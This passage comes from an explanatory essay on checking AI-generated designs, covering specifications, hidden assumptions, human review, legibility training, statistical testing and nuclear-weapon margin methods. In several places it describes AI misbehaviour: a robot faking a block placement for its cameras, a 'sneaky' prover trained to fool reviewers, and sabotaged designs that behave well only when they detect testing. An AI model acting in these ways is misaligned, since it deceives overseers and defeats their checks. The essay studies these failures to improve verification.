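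Stating what an output must never do is harder than stating what it must do, because the prohibitions have to hold in more conditions. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to be highly reliable only in the conditions expected in normal use, but the weapon also has to be safe in fires, crashes and lightning strikes. Someone writing the requirements can list the conditions in which an output must work, but the prohibitions also have to cover conditions that nobody has thought of.

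The list can get long, as a discussion of another imaginary fusion plant shows. In the forum thread *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, one participant suggested specifying the plant as something that takes in water and produces helium and electricity. A reply asked about toxic chemicals, waste heat, interference from the magnets, and escaped nanobots. The suggested solution was to give the AI smaller tasks and have people check each one. This should catch many problems, but a generator that someone could turn into a bomb might be made entirely of parts that each look harmless.

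Testing the "never" half is harder. Weaver describes a Sandia safety group that concluded in the late 1960s that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any estimate, and that the range of possible accidents was too large to cover. He counts roughly 35 accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1960, none with a nuclear detonation. The early accidents were not fair tests, because the weapons involved could not have produced a nuclear detonation. Even if all 35 had been fair tests, they would show with 95% confidence only that the probability of a detonation is below about 8% per accident. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million accidents without a detonation.

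The Energy Department therefore also requires safeguards that people can inspect more directly. Operations on nuclear explosives must have at least two independent measures, each of which would interrupt every credible scenario leading to an unintended detonation. Writing about safeguards in general, Weaver notes that if two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, both fail once in a million times, but only if their failures are independent, which becomes harder to ensure as a system grows more complex. The requirement also depends on someone thinking of the credible scenarios.

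It is sometimes easier to show that a design does no harm than to show that it does what was intended. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, describes a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The network's assessors established innocuity (the absence of harm), but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because they were unsure how well the data represented real use.

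### Assumptions about the world

A user can write down every requirement correctly and still get a bad result, because requirements are about the world and a program acts on the world only through its inputs and outputs. In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how requirements are connected to those inputs and outputs. Zave writes in a summary of their work that the environment is not just the most important thing in requirements but "the only thing".

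In Jackson and Zave's (1995) terms, a *requirement* describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine, and an *assumption* describes the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* explains the distinction to students this way. A *specification* mentions only what the machine can sense or control. Jackson and Zave derive the specification from the requirement by using facts about the environment that hold regardless of what the machine does.

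Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes the relationship as a formula:

{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req

The requirement is satisfied if the machine meets its specification, the assumptions are true, and the properties of the domain, such as physical laws, hold. The specification, assumptions, and domain properties must also be consistent with each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

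His example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the motor speeds up. The controller reads a sensor and sends a signal, but it can't observe the motor or the brake directly.

- Requirement: if the motor speeds up, the handbrake releases.
- Specification: if the sensor reads "up", the controller sends "off".
- Assumptions: the sensor reads "up" exactly when the motor speeds up, and the brake releases exactly when the controller sends "off".

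The requirement is the specification with the sensor reading and the signal replaced by the events they stand for. But the driver wants the brake to release when she is ready to start, and the requirement achieves this only if the motor speeds up exactly when she presses the accelerator and she presses it exactly when she wants to start. On a hot day the air conditioning may speed up the motor instead, and the car then releases its brake while she is still looking at a map, even though the software meets its specification.

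An Airbus A320 that landed in the rain in Warsaw may have had a similar problem. Its braking logic seems to have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the tyres slide on a film of water. Van Lamsweerde recommends working out what could make each critical assumption false.

Checking a program against its specification does not test these assumptions, so someone has to examine them separately. With an AI-generated design, the user may not know what the assumptions are.

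### An evolved circuit

An experiment by Thompson (1996) shows that a design can depend on assumptions nobody has stated. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 logic cells on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to output 5 volts for a 1-kilohertz or 10-kilohertz tone and 0 volts for the other, without a clock to time them.

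The algorithm began with 50 random configurations. It tested each one on the real chip with ten half-second bursts of the two tones, in random order, and scored the difference between the average outputs for each tone. It kept the best configuration and produced 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering the others, favouring those with high scores. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

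Thompson then found which cells mattered by holding the outputs of more and more cells constant and checking whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path to the output. An engineer reading the wiring diagram might have removed them as unnecessary, but holding one of them constant badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

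The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked over the range of about 10°C the chip had experienced during the experiment, but its output became unsteady when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he moved the configuration to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

The score also did not specify which tone should produce the high voltage. Partway through the run, the best circuits changed from a high output for the lower tone to a low one, with no effect on their scores. Thompson was happy to leave this open because it gave the algorithm more ways to succeed. But if the circuit had been connected to an alarm, this reversal could have made the alarm sound for the wrong tone.

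Thompson wanted to see what evolution could do with the full physics of the chip, so none of this was a failure by his standards. For circuits that people could rely on, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would test some of the hidden assumptions, although he acknowledged that nobody could try every combination of conditions.

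### Safe plan identification

In *Safe plan identification and verification*, Yudkowsky (2016) calls the wider problem *safe plan identification*. It concerns an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users instead of pursuing long-term goals of its own. In this definition, the user has to communicate enough for the AI to recognise outcomes in which it has done the task, and to find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects. The user must then be able to confirm that the plan is acceptable by asking further questions.

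*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of asking an AI to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI might paint everything that could conceivably be a car, or use cheaper white paint and pink lighting. In the comments, Christiano described a real case he had heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot instead held the block where it only appeared to be in the slot when viewed through the robot's cameras. The researchers apparently fixed this by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints.

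One method Yudkowsky discusses is for the AI to query the user, for instance before it develops any new technology. If GPT-N had done this, it might have mentioned the bomb without being asked. A commenter on Wentworth's scenario suggested a stricter rule, that the system should help only once it believes the user understands what the request would lead to. Either way, since nobody will read a list of thousands of consequences, the model has to pick out the few the user would care about.

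The AI could also flag ambiguities. Suppose someone trains a program to recognise camouflaged tanks, but all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days. "Tanks" and "sunny days" both fit the examples, so the program should prompt the user to choose between them instead of defaulting to the simpler one. Similarly, a "safe" generator could mean one that is safe to run or one whose plans are safe to publish.

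A related idea is to have the AI stay close to examples that people have already approved. A conservative AI shown 20 burritos would cook another very similar one, and would be unlikely to put poison in it. This approach is less helpful when the user wants something unprecedented, like a garage fusion generator.

Penalising side effects is more ambitious. The hope is that a *big* effect is easier to define than a *bad* one, so an AI that avoids all unnecessary big effects, or checks them with the user, will avoid the bad ones too. Yudkowsky warns that such an AI might freeze its surroundings to keep them from changing, alter people's brains so they don't notice what it has done, or take further actions that cancel the benefits of the task. He therefore also wants an AI that stops trying once it has done reasonably well, instead of searching for every loophole in the definition of a side effect.

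Such a penalty would be difficult to apply to the generator because the effect the user wants, cheap power for everyone, is itself enormous. The bomb would exist only after other people had read the plans, so the penalty would also have to count what those readers might do.

Christiano preferred that the AI learn most of this from people's judgments. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. That seems reasonable for side effects that people notice, but Wentworth's user would have missed the problem and approved the generator. Christiano accepted that evaluating plans well enough would require solving several big research problems.

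### A lock with one correct code

Even a very small request leaves a lot unstated. Suppose a user asks a model to write the software for an electronic lock that must open on one 64-bit code and on nothing else. Let k be the correct code, and let open(x) mean that the program sends the signal to open when someone enters the code x. The specification is then:

For every x in {0,1}⁶⁴: open(x) ⇔ x = k

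The "always" half requires open(k) to be true, which the user can test in a few seconds. The "never" half requires open(x) to be false for every other x, about 18 billion billion wrong codes. If the program also opens on one extra code, a million random tries have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of finding it.

This is a good specification by ordinary standards, because it is short and covers every wrong code without listing any. It still permits all of the following.

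| What the formula leaves out | How a lock could satisfy it and still fail |
|---|---|
| Earlier events | The program opens the lock after a particular series of wrong codes |
| Other inputs | It opens when a message arrives through a maintenance port |
| Timing | It takes an hour to open, or never locks again |
| Secrecy | It shows k on the display |
| The choice of code | The owner sets k to her date of birth |
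| Other actions | The program deletes files on the computer that runs it |
| The hardware | The bolt slides back whenever the power fails |
| Emergencies | The lock stays shut in a fire because nobody inside knows k |

The user can close some of these gaps by strengthening the formula. For example, she could require that at every moment, the program sends the signal only if someone has just entered k. This rules out the series of wrong codes and the maintenance port. If she asks a model to write the stronger formula, she has to check it too, since a formula can look right and still be too weak to exclude a faulty program.

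A formula about the program can't guarantee that the bolt works, so the user has to assume that the bolt moves exactly when the program sends the signal, and then have someone examine the hardware. In the fire, the lock is doing what she asked, so she has to decide whether "on nothing else" was what she wanted.

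## People reading and understanding the output

Once a user has a specification, the simplest check is to ask an expert to read the output. She also gets the specification and usually an explanation of how the output works, then accepts the output, rejects it or admits that she can't tell. Most other checks only compare the output with the written record, but an expert can also notice problems that nobody wrote down, such as a sealed mount that leaves a technician no way to remove the payload.

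An expert may approve an output because she understands it, or only because she found nothing wrong with something she doesn't understand.

### Tests of understanding

The philosopher Henk de Regt proposed that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculations (as summarised in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion, 2026). This criterion doesn't depend on whether people feel they understand something.

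An examiner could turn this into questions for an engineer who says she understands the payload mount:

- *New conditions:* will the payload stay cool if the flight lasts twice as long?
- *A change to the design:* what happens if the workshop leaves out the thinnest rib?
- *Rebuilding:* can she use the same principle to design a mount for a payload half the size?

She has to answer before anyone runs a simulation. If she needs a simulation to answer, she can still verify the mount, but she doesn't understand it in de Regt's sense.

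Rebuilding is probably the hardest of these tests to pass by luck. Mario Krenn, a physicist who designs experiments by computer, developed a program called Theseus with this test in mind. It represents quantum-optics experiments as simple graphs and removes any parts they don't need. One solution created entanglement, a quantum link, between particles with two possible states. Krenn's team immediately saw why it worked and extended it to particles with more states.

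These tests mostly concern the function the user asked for. An engineer could pass all of them and still miss a hidden function, because the examiner wouldn't know to ask about it.

### Radio chips

Engineers designing high-frequency radio chips usually start with a layout of familiar parts and adjust it until it handles signals correctly, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, by a group at Princeton. The group instead specifies how the chip should handle signals, and a deep-learning system generates metal shapes that do this. The system took hours to produce designs that would have taken people weeks, and the designs were more efficient than existing chips, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*.

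The shapes in these AI-generated chip designs look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Engineers know the equations for radio waves in metal and can simulate or measure any shape they are given, so he presumably meant that they have no short account of which part of the shape does what.

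A random-looking shape also has no obvious leftover parts for a reviewer to ask about, so reading it is a poor check of innocuity.

Reviewers may soon have more to read. A modern chip can have two dozen metal layers, and the Princeton work used only one. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a newer method that uses several.

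### Gravitational-wave detectors

The LIGO observatories detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space-time, by comparing laser beams in two arms, each four kilometres long. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better layouts. A program called Urania adjusted the settings of a general template of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters to make a simulated detector as sensitive as possible. It found 50 designs that beat a planned next-generation LIGO detector, even after the researchers had tuned that detector for the same targets.

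Urania is a numerical optimiser, not a neural network, but its designs were still hard to read. Rana Adhikari, a LIGO physicist, called the early ones "just a mess" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

The team made the designs readable in steps:

1. They set each mirror or beam splitter to let through as much light as possible, or as little as possible, and kept the change if the detector's sensitivity barely fell.
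2. They removed the gaps between components that made little difference.
3. They replaced complicated groups of parts with simpler ones that did the same job.
4. They optimised what was left again.

The automated simplification removed most of the lasers. The team then studied three simplified designs in detail and tested their explanations by changing the physics in the simulation. For example, they gave every mirror infinite mass so that light could no longer push it. The comparison showed that, in the design for detecting supernovae, light pressure amplified the signal about a thousandfold but added little noise.

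Simplifying a design may also make it safer, because removing parts the main function doesn't need also removes any hidden function that uses only those parts. It won't remove a hidden function that shares parts with the main one, and it could remove a safety feature that does nothing in normal operation, such as a fuse. Simplifying can also reduce performance. In one design, the team accepted half the sensitivity to get a simpler layout.

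It is not entirely clear how well the team understood the results. The 2023 paper explains the main principles of the three simplified designs. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that after months of work, his team realised one design was probably based on a noise-reduction theory that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. But Krenn and Champion write that half a year of analysis did not reveal the "underlying big picture", and that the team could compute how the designs would perform but could not explain why they worked. The physicists may have identified many of the individual tricks without finding a principle that would let them design the next detector themselves.

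Their knowledge was still useful for checking. The simplified designs had unacceptably high thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirror coatings. The team optimised them again with longer minimum distances between mirrors. They also found that if the simulator checked too few frequencies, Urania produced designs that were sensitive at those frequencies but not between them. Someone who knows what a detector is for would reject such a design, no matter how high it scored.

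Experts can also be wrong about designs that look strange. Adhikari said he would have called the detector design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. When Krenn's student Soren Arlt used related software to find a new way of entangling particles that had never met, Krenn was convinced the result was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis supported it, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment and showed that it worked.

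In the earlier calculation, false alarms had little effect on how large a loss the user could risk. But reviewers raise false alarms mainly about unfamiliar designs, which may be the ones the user wanted a model for. A reviewer who rejects everything that looks odd will mostly approve designs that people could have produced anyway.

### Teaching grandmasters

Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can learn from a machine. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero's internal computation that seemed to be missing from human games. They kept the ideas that another AI system could learn and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters.

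The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles on their own. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves for the same puzzles, along with some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas, which makes this a version of the new-conditions test. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

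| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 1 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square, while AlphaZero first moved it forward to provoke a pawn move and then pulled it back. The pawn move leaves a weakness that later justifies giving up the queen. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculation. He found none of AlphaZero's plans for the concept behind this puzzle in the first round, but two out of four in the last.

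Another grandmaster didn't seem to learn an idea about gaining space instead of winning back material. He found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle, but in a later one he considered the right move and rejected it because his opponent could keep an extra pawn.

The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The four players' gains total 11 puzzles, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The scores may, however, understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. These were also some of the best players in the world, and a workshop is unlikely to have a reviewer of that standard for every design.

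### How well reviewers do

Most reviewers have far less time than those physicists and grandmasters. They also tend to rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that this bias affects experts as well as novices. People miss problems the system didn't flag and follow incorrect advice, and training alone doesn't prevent this.

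Tan cites a 2021 paper in which Bansal and colleagues reported that an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. An explanation can therefore help a reviewer understand an output while making her worse at rejecting bad ones.

For example, suppose 1% of outputs carry a serious fault. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 80% of the sound outputs and 20% of the faulty ones. With explanations, she accepts 95% and 50%. She approves more good work with explanations, but a larger share of what she approves is faulty. Without explanations, acting on her approvals is worthwhile on average if the loss from a faulty output is less than 396 times the benefit of a sound one. With explanations, that limit falls to 188 times. These numbers are invented, but they show why a user should measure how often reviewers accept faulty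 outputs, as well as how much they approve. Having reviewers write down their own predictions before they read the explanation might help.

Reviewers also have to actually read the output. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports on a survey by the code-review company Sonar, in which 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it to a project. About 38% said reviewing it took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, and 61% agreed that it often looks correct but isn't reliable. Sonar sells tools for this problem, and the survey didn't measure how many faults reviewers catch. Still, the results suggest that much less checking may take place than a policy of human review calls for.

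The supply of good reviewers may shrink too. Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, argues that people learn to judge work by doing junior versions of it, which AI is starting to take over. Catalini calls this the "missing junior loop", according to Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*.

### When the reviewer is wrong

So far, the expert's answer has been the standard for judging the machine's, but relying on it is becoming less safe. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and software tools, got 49 right.

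Astra's first score was lower because the team initially marked several of its answers wrong when they differed from the experts'. The experts then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Once they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case.

Reviewers mistaking a model's correct answer for an error should become common as models improve. Suppose a model gets 2 problems in 100 wrong, an expert gets 6 wrong, and they never miss the same one. They disagree on 8 problems, and the model is right on 6 of those. A reviewer who assumes that every disagreement is the model's mistake will be wrong three times out of four.

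Other physics tests have the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited six of them and found that faults in the tests caused 63% of the apparent errors they examined. In many cases, the model had correctly solved a problem whose official solution was wrong.

These results don't mean that a user should defer to the model. Disagreements between Astra and an expert prompted the second look in TheoPhysEval, so if both had made the same mistake, the answer would probably have counted as correct. The problems also had definite numerical answers, unlike a request for a safe mount. A disagreement is a good reason to recheck both answers, ideally without telling the person rechecking which came from the model.

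The better systems' mistakes were also harder to spot. Two weaker models used formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem, which an expert might notice quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors. In one case, it took its starting data from a relevant published paper instead of using the data specified in the question. A reviewer who recognised the paper might have found this reassuring. As models improve, they will make fewer errors, but reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

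Chandra and colleagues also think supervisors should stop giving new researchers such problems as original projects and use them only as exercises. This is Catalini's worry applied to physics, since physicists learn to check calculations partly by adapting published ones.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can train the model to write outputs that are easier to review, instead of improving the reviewer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call an output *legible* if people accept it when it is correct and aren't fooled by similar-looking wrong outputs.

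The team first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

The alternative was a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. Each round worked as follows:

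1. The team trained the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learned to score the correct ones higher.
2. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", at random. A helpful prover should give a correct solution, and a sneaky one should give a wrong solution that looks right.
3. If the verifier scored a solution above average, the prover earned that score when the solution suited its role and lost it otherwise. Solutions that scored below average received a fixed penalty.
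4. They stopped when the sneaky solutions had become as convincing as the helpful ones, added the new solutions to the mixture and trained a fresh verifier.

The verifier became harder to fool over several rounds. The helpful solutions also became easier for the contractors to judge, although no person took part in the training. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often, but they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for accuracy. The team calls this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

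A user can decide whether legibility is worth the loss in accuracy by comparing how many errors reviewers would miss. Suppose a model trained for accuracy is right 95% of the time and reviewers catch a fifth of its errors, while a legible model is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch two thirds. Of 1,000 answers, the first leaves 40 undetected errors and the second about 33. With these invented figures, the less accurate model is slightly safer, although the user has to discard more of its work.

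The experiment also trained the sneaky prover to deceive people better. Its mistakes became more subtle over the rounds, and in a pilot study with some design flaws, the contractors caught fewer of them. Someone who receives only the output can't tell which role the prover was playing, so training for legibility helps most when the model is trying to be helpful. If it isn't, the user depends on how well the verifier, whether a model or a person, was trained to catch that kind of deception.

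The relative size of the two models also mattered. Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and at a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor tuning as the cause of the instability, but they suspect some verifiers are too weak to check the work. If so, this method might also fail when the gap between a designer model and its human readers is large enough.

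The team also had the correct answer to every problem, which nobody has for a new detector. They suggested avoiding the tax by letting the model reason without restriction and then write a separate argument that its answer is correct, but they did not test this. Reviewers would only need to read the argument, and AI critics could help them look for mistakes in it.

### Whether reliable checks are enough

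Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes work, getting a correct answer matters more than people understanding how the model reached it. Krenn and Champion are less sure. They note that independent software can confirm a machine's design without relying on the program that found it, but they ask whether people can safely validate discoveries they don't really understand.

Medicine provides the best-known case for relying on checks. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Patients had good reason to take it in the meantime, because plenty of experience showed that it worked. Understanding the mechanism did not reveal everything about the drug. Around 1980, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, and Vane's discovery does not seem to have led anyone to predict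 that link.

But a drug goes through staged trials and then years of use by many people, so even a rare side effect may show up. A user with one unusual detector or one new weapon component has much less experience to rely on. A program with a deliberate hidden function might also behave well whenever someone appears to be testing it, which a drug can't do.

Reliable checks therefore seem to be enough when the user can test an output many times under the conditions of use and has no reason to suspect sabotage. Sengupta's chips may well meet those conditions in ordinary radio use. The case for understanding the output is stronger when it has to behave well in conditions nobody can reproduce, as with the "never" half of the requirement for nuclear weapons. An explanation of why the design stays safe can apply even to an accident unlike any on record, if the explanation is correct.

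The user may not have to understand the whole design to get this benefit. Tan describes an approach from Bloomfield and Rushby in which engineers surround a component they can't fully assure with a simpler guard that they can. In the electronic lock, for instance, a plain mechanical stop could hold the bolt until a person turns a key. To be confident that the software can't open the door alone, people would then only need to understand the stop and check that the software has no way around it.

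## Testing and simulation

Someone who can't explain a design can still test it by running it under chosen conditions and comparing the results with the specification. A passed test is direct evidence about those conditions only. Any wider conclusion depends on how many tests the design passed and how the tester chose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program that lands aircraft fails on an unknown fraction p of landings. If the trials are independent, it passes one with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, the tester can work out how large p would have to be for such a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

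(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 landings without a failure, the tester can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the program fails on less than about 1% of landings. Strictly, this means a program with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 landings without a failure.

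| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

If the program fails and engineers repair it, they have to start counting tests again, because the repaired program is a different one. Similarly, a user who tests a sample of a designer model's outputs to decide whether to trust the rest needs a new sample when the model is updated. Tan notes that guarantees based on a sample hold only for the model configuration that produced it.

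A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but they observed that the cost rarely allows more than ten.

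Although programs don't wear out, Butler and Finelli give them a failure rate. They treat a program's failures as random because its inputs arrive unpredictably and only some of them trigger a fault.

They also considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating from repairs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the ten-hour target after 23 repairs. But the remaining faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the last of them would take hundreds of thousands of years.

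Slow systems are an exception because they can be tested faster than they run. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes 16 months. This might suit an AI-generated program that makes one decision a day. Butler and Finelli doubted that it would help much with real-time control, where inputs arrive many times a second. Slower systems also tend to do more computing for each input, and someone has to check whether every answer was right.

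Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Testing alone can be enough for an output that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 uses, as long as trials are cheap and failures do little harm.

### When tests differ from use

The rule of three assumes the trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose the landing program passes 3,000 simulated landings, all on dry runways. The rule puts its failure rate below one in 1,000, but only for dry runways. If a tenth of real landings are in the rain and the program fails all of them, its true failure rate is 10%, a hundred times the supposed limit.

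Testers can choose test conditions for a familiar product from records of past use, but a new kind of design has no such records, so they have to guess which conditions to test. Thompson's evolved circuit worked perfectly in the laboratory where it evolved, and he discovered its dependence on temperature only by heating and cooling it.

A sabotaged design may behave as intended in tests and differently in real use. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this risk with malware that detects a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing programs, and stays inactive until it reaches a real target. If a design can detect that it is being tested, passing even a billion tests is evidence only of how it behaves during tests. Testers can make detection harder by running tests under real operating conditions, with the equipment the design will actually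 control.

### A second code for the lock

Suppose an electronic lock is meant to open on only one 64-bit code but also opens on a second. A tester tries a trillion codes at random, which takes about 12 days at a million codes a second. There are about 18 billion billion possible codes, so the probability of finding the unwanted one is about 5 in 100 million.

If none of the trillion codes tested opens the lock, the rule of three limits the fraction of wrong codes that open it to about 3 in a trillion, which could still be about 55 million codes. This should reassure an owner worried about burglars guessing at random, since each guess would have less than a 3-in-a-trillion chance of working. It gives no assurance against someone who already knows one of the unwanted codes.

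Well-chosen tests can do much better than random ones. For example, a programming mistake might make the lock ignore the last of the code's 64 binary digits, so that it opens on exactly two codes. A trillion random tries would almost certainly miss the extra code. A tester who thinks about likely mistakes could find it in well under a second by trying the 64 codes that differ from the correct one in a single digit.

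Testers also use *coverage* measures, which record how much of a program the tests have run. If the unwanted code has its own line in the lock's program, the coverage report will show that no test has reached that line, and someone can then inspect it. But the lock that ignores a digit may have only one line that compares codes. Testing one correct code and one wrong one would run that line with both possible results, giving full coverage without revealing the fault.

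*Fuzzing* automatically feeds a program large numbers of random or damaged inputs and checks for crashes. In 1990, Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin crashed between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix tools they tested this way. Many modern fuzzers also track which code each input runs (its coverage). When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and modifies it further, so later inputs can reach parts of the program that purely random ones would almost never reach.

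Fuzzing is best at finding failures that are easy to recognise, such as crashes. An opened lock isn't obviously wrong, so the tester has to give the fuzzer a rule for which openings count as failures.

A stress test pushes an output beyond its expected conditions. If the payload mount carries twice its normal load, the user learns more about its strength than from another test at the normal load. This assumes that more load always makes failure more likely, which is reasonable for a metal mount but much less so for software, where a fault may depend on one particular date or message.

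### Simulation in place of a full test

Full testing is sometimes prohibited. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in the early 1990s, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories must still report each year on whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, according to the National Academies. In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU) to help with these assessments.

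Sandia can test many of its non-nuclear components under realistic conditions. Los Alamos and Livermore can't test a complete nuclear explosive package, so they rely heavily on simulation, as the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* explains. They combine simulation with data from past nuclear tests, new experiments without a nuclear explosion, and expert judgment.

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the method in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005). The report illustrates it with a petrol engine, in which the fuel ignites only if the spark has enough energy. Just below that threshold, the engine's output falls off a "cliff", but well above it, a bit more spark energy makes almost no difference. Engineers need to know how far the spark energy is from the threshold and how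 sure they are of that distance.

The *uncertainty*, U, is how far the spark might fall short of its design value. The *margin*, M, is what is left after subtracting both the uncertainty and the threshold:

M = design value − U − threshold

For example, if a spark needs 20 units of energy, the design provides 50 and the uncertainty is 10, then M is 20 and M/U is 2. The laboratories make an equivalent calculation for each critical stage of a weapon's operation, which they call a *gate*.

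The M/U ratio needed depends on what U means and how the spark varies. If U is an absolute limit on the shortfall, any positive margin is enough. If U is one standard deviation and the spark follows a bell curve, a ratio of 2 means about one failure in 740 starts. But some distributions have *long tails*, meaning that extreme values are much more common. If the spark follows one of these, the Lorentzian, and U is its half-width, the same ratio means about one failure in ten. Reducing that to one in 740 would require a ratio of about 235.

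Eardley and colleagues describe the long tail of a distribution, in everyday terms, as the chance that something is "broken". The laboratories have too few data on the nuclear parts of a weapon to measure the distribution's shape, so they estimate it from simulations and expert judgment.

The report also tried to measure how reliable the experts' predictions were. The United States had carried out nearly 1,200 nuclear tests, and the group estimated from informal conversations that about 24 of them, or 2%, had surprised the people who planned them. This is only a rough guide, because some tests deliberately explored uncertain conditions, and the weapons now in the stockpile received more careful analysis than earlier ones. Still, it gives some record of the experts' judgment, and an AI designer has no comparable record with weapons.

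In their review, Eardley and colleagues called QMU highly promising but unfinished, and said it was critical to identify every way a weapon could fail. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* considered the method sound and valuable but found the laboratories' list of gates and margins incomplete, so good ratios at the listed gates could not show whether a weapon would pass the missing ones.

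The ratios could also be hard to compare. The National Academies' chapter reports that for the 2007 assessment Los Alamos set U at two standard deviations and Livermore at one. If both had defined the margin as the distance from the design value to the threshold, Livermore's ratio for the same weapon would have been twice Los Alamos's. The chapter also warns that raising one margin could cause a different kind of failure. For instance, making a weapon more certain to work might make it less safe in an accident.

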